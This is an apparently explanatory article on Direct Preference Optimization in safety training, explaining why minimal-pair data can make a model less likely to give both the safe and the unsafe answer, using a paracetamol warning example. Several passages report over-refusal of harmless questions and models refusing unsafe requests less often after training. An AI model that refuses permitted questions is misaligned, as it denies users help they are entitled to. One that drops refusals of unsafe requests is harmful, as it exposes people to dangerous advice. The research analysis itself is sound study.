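# Minimal-pair preference data in safety training: when contrastive training suppresses both the safe and the unsafe answer

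## What contrastive preference training asks for when two answers are nearly the same

Preference training is a stage in building a language model where the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labeled as better. Developers use it to make models more helpful and, in safety work, to make them decline dangerous requests and keep dangerous advice out of ordinary answers. A natural way to build safety data is to write a good answer, change one sentence to make it harmful, and train the model to prefer the original. Two answers that differ only by such a small edit form a minimal pair. Minimal pairs are attractive because the answers differ only in the point the developer wants to teach, but a model can learn to tell them apart while becoming less likely to give either one.

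### Tokens, log-probabilities and preference pairs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and on the text so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

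$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. A product of many numbers below one is tiny, so researchers take its logarithm. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is never above zero, and the closer it lies to zero the likelier the answer. A drop of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7, and a drop of 10 divides it by about 22,000.

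Before preference training, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce given answers by directly raising their log-probability, without comparing them with other answers. Developers then typically keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, to measure later changes against. Each example in the preference data consists of a prompt, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Papers also call the two answers chosen and rejected, or winning and losing. The answers may come from an existing dataset or from the model itself, in which case people or another AI system choose between them.

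Take a question about a common painkiller: will paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, help with a headache? The preferred answer has three sentences:

> Paracetamol can relieve a headache. If you have three or more alcoholic drinks a day, talk to a doctor before taking it. Adults can take one or two 500 mg tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in a day.

The rejected answer has the same first and last sentences, but the middle one reads, "If you have three or more alcoholic drinks a day, you can take it as usual." The two answers differ by only a dozen or so words. The dose matches the advice in *Paracetamol for adults*, from the NHS, the British health service. The warning is based on *Acetaminophen*, a page from the FDA, the US drug regulator, that links this level of drinking to a risk of severe liver damage. The NHS allows normal drinking with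 the drug, so the edited sentence is unsafe only because it addresses heavy drinkers.

### The DPO loss

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced the most widely studied method for training on such pairs in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. For one pair, the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

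$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The first logarithm inside the square brackets measures how much the preferred answer's log-probability has changed from the reference, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. Their difference is the margin. The sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, so the loss approaches zero as the margin grows, without reaching zero. The developer sets the positive constant $\beta$, which scales the margin. A smaller $\beta$ requires a larger margin to reach the same loss.

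The formula comes from a standard model of human judgement, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards. DPO expresses the reward of an answer through the language model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the rewards of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted. This avoids having to compute a sum over every possible answer, which would be infeasible. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies this cancellation as a likely source of trouble, because the remaining objective holds too little information for the model to learn how probable each answer should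 be.

An example with invented numbers for the painkiller pair shows how the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the safe answer a log-probability of −40 and the unsafe answer −42. Training starts from this model, so the margin is initially 0 and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. After training, the log-probabilities are −55 for the safe answer and −75 for the unsafe one. They have fallen by 15 and 33, so the margin is $-15-(-33) = 18$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is $-\ln\sigma(1.8)$, or about 0.153.

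By the measure that training optimises, this is a clear success. Yet the safe answer is now about three million times less likely than before. Other outcomes earn exactly the same loss:

| Outcome | Safe answer | Unsafe answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Safe rises, unsafe falls | −37 | −57 | 18 | 0.153 |
| Both fall | −55 | −75 | 18 | 0.153 |
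| Both rise | −20 | −40 | 18 | 0.153 |

The reference model enters the loss for this pair only as a constant, the initial gap of 2 between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it does not hold the preferred answer near its starting level. Both log-probabilities could fall by another 100 without changing the loss.

In this minimal pair, the opening sentence about headaches has the same tokens after the same prompt in both answers, so it adds the same amount to both log-probabilities and cancels out of the margin. Even if that sentence became a thousand times less likely under the model, the loss for this pair would not change. The dosing sentence follows different text in each answer, so its contributions may not cancel exactly, though they will often be close.

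The outcome in the table's last row can also occur. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, tracked both log-probabilities during training on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Both trended upwards in one run and downwards in another, and the margin widened each time. In safety training, a rise in both means the unsafe answer has become more likely. The loss permits all of these outcomes, and which one occurs depends on how strongly the gradients of the two answers overlap.

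### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the fall in the preferred answer's probability its usual name, likelihood displacement. They define it as a drop, over preference training, in both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers in the dataset, and they apply the term to a single pair in the same way. For one pair under DPO, if the margin grew while the preferred answer's log-probability fell, the rejected answer's log-probability must have fallen further.

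The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so when both answers in a pair lose probability, other answers must gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the answers that gain are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* gives a toy example with three possible answers. A model starts with a probability of 0.4 for A and 0.3 each for B and C, and trains on one comparison, in which B is preferred to A. Too much optimisation can lower the probabilities of both A and B, which raises C's even though C never appeared in the data. For example, if A fell to 0.05 and B to 0.15, the model would favour B over A by three to one, which is what the training rewards, but it would answer C 80% of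 the time.

Measurements on real models look much like the invented painkiller numbers. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic-HH, a public collection of preference pairs about helpful and harmless answers. Under standard DPO, the log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected answers by 26.35, so the margin grew by 14.45. A developer watching only the margin would have seen steady progress. But the log-probability of unrelated answers, which the training was not meant to discourage, fell by 27.55. These were ordinary preference pairs, not minimal ones, so displacement can occur without near-identical wording.

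Razin and colleagues list six groups that had already reported falling probabilities for preferred answers in 2024, led by Pal, Lifan Yuan, Rafailov, Tajwar, Pang and Liu. Rafailov's group attributed the drop to the SFT stage that comes before DPO, while Tajwar's attributed it to limited model capacity and the large number of training examples. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven publications that describe the effect, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats it as a critical problem.

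### One wording and the behaviour behind it

A fall in an answer's log-probability may matter less than it seems to. A value of −40 corresponds to about four chances in a billion billion, so no user was ever going to see the exact three-sentence painkiller answer, before or after training. Users are affected by the combined probability of every answer that warns heavy drinkers, however worded. That total might rise from 90% to 95% while the trained wording becomes three million times rarer, because the model now tends to write "Heavy drinkers should check with a pharmacist first". It might also drop to 20%. We can't tell these two cases apart from the log-probability of one text. Wording and behaviour are nearly the same thing only when an answer is a single token, such as Yes or No.

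The fall is still a reason to look, because an update that changes one text also changes others like it. When both painkiller answers lose probability, the model might do any of the following instead:

- It gives the same warning in other words, which is the benign case.
- It explains headaches and doses correctly but leaves alcohol out, so that a heavy drinker learns nothing about the risk.
- It declines to discuss medicines at all. The question was harmless, so this is over-refusal.
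- It rambles, repeats itself or loses the thread.
- It tells heavy drinkers, in a sentence that was not in the training data, that they have nothing to worry about.

The last outcome is clearly catastrophic. The outcomes in between are harder to classify, and a missing warning may do as much damage as a false reassurance. Theory offers limited help, since Razin and colleagues say that for answers of ordinary length it is hard to describe in general which kinds gain probability.

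Experiments have found that contrastive training can make models refuse more often or less often. *Suan* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method of the same name, compared it with DPO and with SafeDPO, a related method. When DPO and SafeDPO were used to train Gemma-2, an open Google model, the likelihood of preferred answers fell sharply. Averaged over all the base models in the study, both methods scored among the best on harmlessness, but they led to more over-refusal and poorer writing. The likelihood curves come from one model and the scores from several, so the link between them is suggestive at best. Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests, but the models refused less often after training.

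### Three kinds of similarity

Pal and colleagues offered the explanation most relevant to minimal pairs. Yuan and colleagues report that Pal's group saw the preferred answer's log-probability fall under DPO when the edit distance between the two answers was small. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The painkiller pair has a small edit distance compared with the length of its answers.

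But edit distance measures only shared text, and answers in safety data can be similar in other ways. Suppose a user asks how to crush paracetamol into their father's drink without his noticing. One answer might be "I can't help with that", and another "Giving a person medicine in secret is dangerous, and I won't explain how." They share almost no words, yet both refuse. If a rater prefers the fuller refusal, the two answers form a same-type pair, meaning that they do the same thing whether or not they share wording. Such pairs often arise when a model that already refuses most harmful requests generates both candidates. The earlier painkiller pair has nearly identical text but opposite advice. Two refusals that differ by one word would be both a minimal pair and a same-type pair.

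Prompts can also resemble each other. Someone might ask how to crush paracetamol into a drink for a father who cannot swallow tablets. The wording is close to that of the harmful request, but here the model should help. Developers use matched prompts like these two to teach a model when to refuse and when to help. Each term of the DPO loss covers one prompt, so the loss never compares answers across the two. Training on one prompt affects the answers to the other only because the same parameters produce both.

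Razin and colleagues accept that small edits led to displacement in the controlled settings that Pal and colleagues studied. They then sorted pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset, by edit distance and trained models on groups from different parts of the ranking. Edit distance did not predict displacement. The preferred answers became more likely in almost every group, and the few decreases were minor. A score based on the model's internal representations of the two answers identified the pairs that caused displacement, which suggests that shared wording matters through how the model represents it.

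## Why shared wording makes both answers lose probability

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities. All answers share these parameters, so lowering one answer's probability also changes the probabilities of others. The effect is strongest on answers that respond to parameter changes in a similar way, as answers with mostly the same words usually do. Yuan and colleagues worked out that under DPO, the change in the probability of each answer in a preference pair depends on the other answer as well as on itself, an effect they call gradient entanglement.

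### One training step on one pair

The gradient of an answer's log-probability has one entry for each parameter, which is the rate at which the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. The gradient points in the direction in which the answer's log-probability grows fastest, and its length, the norm $\|g\|$, measures how sensitive the log-probability is to changes in the parameters. The preferred answer's gradient is $g^+$ and the rejected answer's is $g^-$. Their inner product, $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$, is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is positive if a small step along one gradient also raises the other answer's log-probability, and negative if the step lowers it.

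DPO reduces its loss in small steps. For a single pair, one step changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g^+ - g^-), \qquad C = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $m$ the current margin. The factor $C$ is positive and shrinks as the margin grows. The step goes along the preferred answer's gradient and against the rejected answer's. When the step is small, an answer's log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the step, which gives

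$$\Delta \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\left(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\right),$$

$$\Delta \ln \pi(y^- \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2\right).$$

In the upper formula, the squared norm is how much the preferred answer gains from its own upward push, and the inner product is how much it loses because the same step pushes the rejected answer down. Subtracting the lower formula from the upper one gives the change in the margin, $C\,\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$. This is never negative, so to this approximation a step on the pair can't shrink the margin, whatever happens to the probabilities of the individual answers.

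Suppose the squared norms are 4 for the preferred answer and 9 for the rejected one, the inner product is 5, and $C$ is 1. The preferred answer's log-probability changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected answer's by 5 − 9 = −4. Both have become less likely, and the margin has grown by 3. Other values lead to the other two possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Squared norm, preferred | Squared norm, rejected | Inner product | Change, preferred | Change, rejected | Margin gain |
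|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers move apart | 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | 7 |
| Both fall | 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| Both rise | 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | 3 |

The preferred answer gains probability and the rejected one loses it as long as the inner product is smaller than both squared norms. If the inner product lies between the two, both answers lose probability when the rejected answer has the larger norm, and both gain it when the preferred answer does. The preferred answer can't lose probability while the rejected one gains it, because that would shrink the margin.

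Dividing the inner product by the two norms gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The preferred answer's probability falls when the cosine similarity exceeds $\|g^+\|/\|g^-\|$. In the example, the norms are 2 and 3, so the limit is 0.67, and the cosine similarity of 0.83 exceeds it. If the norms were equal, the limit would be 1 and the preferred answer's probability could not fall. It can fall only if the rejected answer has the longer gradient, but the more the gradients overlap, the smaller the difference in length needs to be. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, both answers lose probability once the preferred gradient is just over 5% shorter than the rejected one.

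Both conditions are common. Mouiche and Bahi, who derive the same relation, note that the inner product is frequently positive because the two answers share a prompt and the model's representations of its vocabulary. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer's gradient was longer. The way models compute probabilities helps explain why. A model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAW-PO* that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has a total size of $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 95% contributes only 0.1, while one with a probability of 5% contributes 1.9. Measurements in *ConfPO* (2025) show that less likely tokens also had larger gradients in the model's parameters, in both preferred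 and rejected answers.

DPO may add to the imbalance during training because it makes rejected answers less likely. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, argue that the rejected answer's gradient becomes extremely large as its probability approaches zero, and that this lowers the preferred answer's probability through the tokens the two answers share. The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size looks overstated. They write the gradient of a log-probability as the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. The denominator approaches zero, but so does the numerator. Under the formula in *GAW-PO*, no single token's gradient with respect to the logits can exceed 2, and the factor $C$ shrinks as the margin widens.

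The two formulas describe one small step on one pair. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) derives their equivalent for training in infinitely small steps. It also covers losses that weight the two gradients differently, which shifts the limits at which an answer starts to fall or rise. Ordinary training averages over a batch of pairs and usually uses an optimizer such as AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* that both practices change the actual update. Other pairs in the batch can therefore lower a preferred answer's probability, even if a step on its own pair would have raised it.

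### Before, at and after the edit

An answer's gradient, like its log-probability, is a sum over its tokens. Wu and colleagues write the change for a single token as $C$ times the inner product of that token's gradient with $g^+ - g^-$. Their version averages over tokens, whereas standard DPO sums over them. If this inner product is negative, a token of the preferred answer loses probability even though the margin grows. In a minimal pair, whether a token gains or loses probability depends largely on its position.

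The shared opening cancels out of the step, as it does out of the margin, because each of its tokens contributes the same gradient to $g^+$ and $g^-$. While training models to extract structured records from documents, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (*TAB-PO*, 2026) found a drawback of this cancellation. If a model gives a correct token in the shared opening too low a probability, DPO does not directly raise it.

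For the rest of the answer, Yuan and colleagues use a simplified model in which training adjusts the logits directly and the two answers differ in one token. Let $a$ be the probability of the preferred token at the edited position and $b$ that of the rejected token. With $C$ set to 1, the preferred token's log-probability changes by

$$1 + b - a,$$

which can't be negative. (The paper's main text prints $a$ and $b$ the other way round, but the derivation in its appendix gives this form.) By the same reasoning, the rejected token changes by $-(1 + a - b)$. If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.3, the preferred token gains 0.8 and the rejected one loses 1.2. The two tokens compete for the same place after the same text, so raising one and lowering the other are compatible goals. One-word answers such as Yes and No consist of nothing but the edit, and the theory predicts that DPO will move them apart.

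After the edit, the two answers have the same tokens again, but those tokens now follow different text. Let $p$ be the probability of a shared token after the preferred wording and $q$ its probability after the rejected wording. The theorem adopts an assumption from Pal's group that $p$ is at least as large as $q$, and that every other token is no more likely after the preferred wording than after the rejected one. The calculation also applies the same update to the predictions in both contexts, as a stand-in for the parameters they share in a real model.

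Under these conditions the two copies of the token push its logit in opposite directions. The copy in the preferred answer pushes it up with a strength of $1-p$, and the copy in the rejected answer pushes it down with a strength of $1-q$. Since $p$ is the larger probability, the downward push is stronger. The token's log-probability in the preferred answer changes by

$$-(1-p)(p-q) - \sum_{j} p_j\,(q_j - p_j),$$

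where $j$ runs over all other tokens in the vocabulary, and $p_j$ and $q_j$ are their probabilities after the preferred and the rejected wording. Both parts are zero or negative.

If $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.6$ and only one other token could follow, the shared token loses 0.06 in the preferred answer and 0.24 in the rejected one. The margin grows by 0.18, so the training loss falls even though the model has become worse at continuing the safe answer. One drop of 0.06 is small compared with the gain of 0.8 at the edit, but fourteen of them exceed it. Yuan and colleagues therefore conclude that the preferred answer loses more probability as the shared ending gets longer.

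The total loss depends on how predictable the shared tokens are as well as how many there are. If a token is nearly certain in both contexts, with $p = 0.99$ and $q = 0.98$, the loss per token drops to 0.0002, and it would take 4,000 such tokens to cancel the gain at the edit. In this simplified model, a stock phrase at the end of an answer therefore loses much less probability than an ending whose wording depends on what came before.

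The assumption can also fail, because the shared ending is not necessarily easier to predict after the preferred wording. If it is easier to predict after the rejected wording, the upward push is stronger and the ending gains probability in both answers, including the unsafe one.

*Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) describes this conflict for any token that appears in both answers, even when the surrounding text differs. Training pushes the token's probability up in the preferred answer and down in the rejected one, through the same parameters. The paper infers that DPO has difficulty updating the model at such tokens. The analysis by position is more specific because it separates tokens before the edit, where the two pushes cancel exactly, from tokens after it, where they usually leave a remainder.

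### Moving the warning in the painkiller answer

In the painkiller pair, the safe and unsafe versions of the middle sentence both begin "If you have three or more alcoholic drinks a day". Only then do they part, into "talk to a doctor before taking it" and "you can take it as usual". A developer could put this sentence first, in the middle or last without changing the advice. The two answers share 40 words in every case, but the words fall differently around the edit:

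| Position of the warning | Shared words before the edit | Shared words after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 30 |
| Middle | 15 | 25 |
| Last | 40 | 0 |

If the warning comes first, the sentences about headaches and doses both come after the edit. If the model predicts them better after the safe advice, they lose probability in both answers. Both sentences are correct, but they also appear in the rejected answer, and DPO pushes down the probability of every token in that answer. Dutulescu and colleagues make the same point about rejected answers in general, which are rarely entirely wrong and may contain valid facts or correct calculations.

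If the warning is in the middle, the headache sentence becomes part of the shared opening, so the direct pushes on its probability cancel. The dosing sentence still follows the warning and can still lose probability. If the warning comes last, no shared words follow the edit, so the loss that the theorem describes at the end of the answer does not occur.

The theorem's assumption may not hold for this pair, though. The model may well give the sentence on how many tablets to take a higher probability after "you can take it as usual" than after advice to see a doctor first. If so, training would tend to raise that sentence's probability in both answers. A developer can check by comparing these two probabilities.

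Unlike the theorem's setting, the pair also has an edit of several words. Only "talk" and "you" compete for the same position after identical text. The later words of the two phrases follow different text, so their training updates need not combine as neatly as those for two competing tokens. We can use the table to rank the three positions by how much shared wording each one exposes, but not to predict how much probability the safe answer will lose.

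Placing the edit last does not fully protect the preferred answer either. Training does not act directly on the shared opening, but the opening's probability depends on the same parameters that the edited words change, so it can drift. Yuan and colleagues analyse this for answers that differ only in their last token. In their model, training adjusts only the final layer of the network, and the probability at the last position starts out evenly spread over a set of candidate tokens. If $D$ is the change in the log-probability of the whole opening, measured in units of the log-probability gained by the preferred answer's last token, then the preferred answer's log-probability changes by $1 + D$ and the rejected answer's by $-1 + D$.

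$D$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels out of the margin. When $D$ is between −1 and 1, the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. If $D$ is −1.5, the preferred answer changes by −0.5 and the rejected one by −2.5, so both become less likely. If $D$ is +1.5, both become more likely. Yuan and colleagues expect $D$ to fall outside this range more often for longer openings, because more tokens contribute to it. This is at most a tendency, because the contributions of different tokens can offset each other.

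### Four answer formats on GPT-2 small

Yuan and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. The prompts were tweets with a clearly positive or negative mood, such as "1 week to my Birthday!". The preferred answer named the right sentiment and the rejected answer the opposite one. After a round of SFT, the researchers trained the model with DPO on four versions of the data, which differed only in the wording around the edited word:

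| Format | Preferred answer to a positive tweet | Log-probability of preferred answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. | Rose |
| Short ending | Positive sentiment. | Fell |
| Long ending | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Fell further |
| Opening and ending | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Did not rise |

The edit distance is one word in all four formats, so it can't explain the differences by itself. Adding a single shared word after the edit turned a rise into a fall, and adding four more made the fall larger. The theorem predicts this order.

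The gradients also fit the explanation. The cosine similarity between the two answers' gradients soon became negative for one-word answers and stayed negative. It was positive for answers with a shared ending, and higher when the ending was longer. The researchers used the fourth format to compare gradients token by token. The gradients of "positive" and "negative" had a similarity below zero, so training on these words helped separate the two answers' probabilities. The words common to both answers had much higher similarities, in some cases close to 1. The similarity for whole answers can therefore be strongly positive even when the gradients of the one word that distinguishes them have a negative similarity.

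According to the formulas, the preferred answer should fall only when the cosine similarity exceeds the ratio of the norms. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity never exceeded this ratio for the short and long endings, yet the preferred answers fell. They suggest that the approximation, which holds for small steps, may be too loose to locate the limit. Another possible explanation is that the model trains on batches of pairs. All the pairs in this dataset use the same few words, and the preferred and rejected answers swap places when a tweet is negative, so a step on one pair must affect the answers in many others. The condition for a single pair leaves out these effects. Either way, the experiment supports the claim that longer shared endings do more harm, but it does not support using the formal condition to predict whether a given answer will fall.

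### Longer answers and larger models

The same researchers looked for the effect in ordinary preference data, using the TL;DR summaries and two larger open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They started from instruction-tuned versions, did no further SFT, and trained each model for one pass over the data with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected summaries tended to fall, and those of the rejected summaries fell further.

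On both models, the two curves also rose and fell together from step to step, as expected if most of each update acts on something the two summaries share. The team also saw joint movement with eight other preference losses, although losses with an added term for the preferred answer kept its probability rising. These runs show that joint movement is not limited to a tiny model and answers of a few words. They can't show that shared wording causes it, because the summaries in each pair were not minimal edits of each other and the researchers did not vary how much text the summaries shared.

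Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, came closer to isolating the role of shared words. They counted tokens in Anthropic-HH, a collection of answer pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Just 69 tokens made up 55.1% of the text in the answers and 85.9% of the overlap between the two answers in a pair. Tokens this common are mostly function words, punctuation and formatting marks, so even two answers that nobody wrote as a minimal pair share a good deal of text.

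The researchers then took saved checkpoints from DPO training and computed the gradients of the two answers twice, once with all tokens and once without the terms for the most frequent ones, keeping the parameters and text the same. Leaving out the frequent tokens lowered the average cosine similarity between the gradients at every checkpoint they measured, which is direct evidence that shared tokens help align them. The preferred answer could still lose probability without those tokens, because removing terms also changes the norms of the gradients, and whether an answer's probability falls depends on the norms as much as on the overlap. Saini and colleagues add that the probability of a token left out of the preference score can still change during training, because the token shares parameters with those that remain.

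## Where the lost probability goes, and how refusals can fall

The gradients of the two answers determine whether both become less likely. Which other answers become more likely depends instead on how the model represents all the tokens it could have written. Razin and colleagues worked this out for one-token answers, where training a model to prefer one word can make a word with the opposite meaning more likely. They also trained two models only to refuse unsafe requests, and both ended up refusing fewer of them.

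### Output vectors

To predict the next token, a language model uses a neural network to turn the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $w_z$ of the same length, and the token's logit is the inner product $\langle w_z, h\rangle$. Moving $h$ in the direction of $w_z$ therefore raises that token's logit.

Suppose the preferred and rejected answers are single tokens with output vectors $w_+$ and $w_-$. Training moves the hidden state in the direction $w_+ - w_-$, which widens the gap between the two logits. The same movement changes the logits of all other tokens. Razin and colleagues show that the log-probability of any third token $z$ changes at a rate proportional to

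$$\langle w_z,\; w_+ - w_-\rangle + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every third token. The third token that gains most is therefore the one whose output vector aligns best with the preferred vector minus the rejected vector. It need not mean anything like the preferred token.

An invented example with a single axis shows what can go wrong. Put the output vector of Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2, and start with a hidden state of 0, so that all three words are equally likely. If the training pair prefers No to Never, the difference is −1 − (−2) = +1, and one step moves the hidden state to +1. The logit of Yes rises by 1, that of No falls by 1 and that of Never falls by 2. No has gained on Never, as the loss requires, but Yes has gained on both. If the pair prefers No to Yes, the difference is −2 and the hidden state moves the other way:

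| Training pair | Hidden state | Yes | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| No preferred to Never | +1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| No preferred to Yes | −2 | 0.2% | 11.9% | 87.9% |

The probability of No ends up at about 12% in both cases. In the first, the model now answers Yes, which is catastrophic displacement. In the second, the probability has moved to Never, which is benign if a firmer no is as good as a plain one.

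Training also adjusts the output vectors, and this works in the preferred token's favour. Let $a$ and $b$ be the current probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens, and let $\bar w$ be the average of all output vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The preferred token's log-probability then changes at a rate proportional to

$$(1 - a + b)\,\|h\|^2 + \langle w_+ - \bar w,\; w_+ - w_-\rangle.$$

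The first part comes from the change in the output vectors and is never negative. The second comes from the movement of the hidden state, and is negative when the average output vector lies further along the direction of movement than the preferred token's vector. When the pair prefers No to Never, No lies at −1 and the average at −2/3, so the second part is −1/3. The first part is zero only because the example starts from a hidden state of 0. In a real model both parts contribute, and the preferred token loses probability when the second is negative and larger in magnitude than the first.

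Real output vectors also have far more than one dimension. The difference $w_+ - w_-$ has one piece along the preferred token's vector and another at right angles to it. For No and Never in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the first piece is 0.16 long and the second is 3.14, so almost none of the movement is towards No. The second piece was longer in all six combinations of model and word pair that the researchers measured. Directions among output vectors often correspond to meanings, so the researchers think the probability can go to words that are unrelated or opposite to the preferred one.

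### Yes, No and Never in three models

The experiments used Persona, a dataset of statements. In each prompt, the researchers asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and the answer was one token. After a short round of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, they ran DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt. They did this ten times for each pair of words, usually with different prompts, and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step. At least five runs remained for each pair.

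| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Drop in the preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes; other spellings of No |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah; other spellings of No |
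| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never; other spellings of Sure |

"Other spellings" include versions with a lower-case first letter or a leading space, which a model treats as separate tokens. When the preferred and rejected words were opposites, the probability went to harmless variants of the preferred word. Words with a different meaning gained probability only when the two words were similar. The one-axis example shows the same pattern.

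Each run had one prompt and two one-word answers, so the drops can't come from a large dataset, long answers or shared wording around an edit. The preferred token's probability still dropped in all six cases when the researchers skipped SFT, which counts against the view of Rafailov's group that SFT is the cause. It also dropped under IPO, a DPO variant that targets a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one.

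Each drop in the table, though, is the largest fall between any two steps of a run, averaged over the runs, rather than the change from the start of training to the end. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer Yes to No, Yes gained 0.87 in the first five steps and then lost most of that gain. At step 100 it was still 0.18 above its starting point, so the preferred answer had become more likely over the whole run.

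The rise of opposite words was mostly brief as well. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer No to Never, Yes gained an average of 0.40 in probability by step 5 and was among the top three gainers in all eight remaining runs. By step 25, two other spellings of No had gained 0.99 between them, which left almost nothing for Yes. On Llama-3-8B, Maybe, No and Never were each among the top gainers in just one of five runs at step 5, and by step 25 Sure itself had gained 0.85 on average. The opposite word rose most consistently on OLMo-1B, under both DPO and IPO, and on Gemma-2B without SFT.

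A brief reversal may still matter in practice. Developers usually go through a dataset once or a few times rather than training 100 times on one prompt, so the first steps on a pair may be the only ones.

With many prompts, the other pairs in the dataset also affect where the probability goes. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues derive two ways in which another pair can lower the probability of a preferred token. The other pair can reject the same token. It can also involve two different tokens, if the model, given the original prompt, already assigns a higher probability to the other pair's preferred token than to its rejected one. In that case, probability tends to move to the other pair's preferred token. Both results assume that the hidden states of the two prompts have a positive inner product, which held for every pair of prompts they checked.

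### Frozen and moving hidden states

These results seem to contradict Yuan and colleagues, who proved that for one-token answers, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The results differ because Yuan and colleagues' proof freezes the hidden states and trains only the output vectors, which make up the last layer, while Razin and colleagues let both change.

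With a frozen hidden state, the second part of the formula for the preferred token disappears, leaving $(1 - a + b)\,\|h\|^2$, which can't be negative. Razin and colleagues prove this for any starting probabilities, whereas Yuan and colleagues assume that the model spreads its probability evenly over a set of tokens. If the example with Yes, No and Never started from a hidden state other than 0 and kept it frozen, training would push the output vectors of No and Never apart and leave the vector of Yes unchanged, so No could only gain probability.

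The two theories therefore agree where they overlap. Normal fine-tuning changes the layers that produce the hidden state, so the guarantee doesn't apply and a fall is possible but not certain. In the sentiment test on GPT-2 small, the probabilities of the one-word answers Positive and Negative did move apart. Those answers were also opposites, and the later experiments found only harmless displacement for such pairs.

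### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, gave another account of where the probability goes. They found that when training lowers the probability of an answer the model was already unlikely to give, most of the freed probability goes to the answer that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

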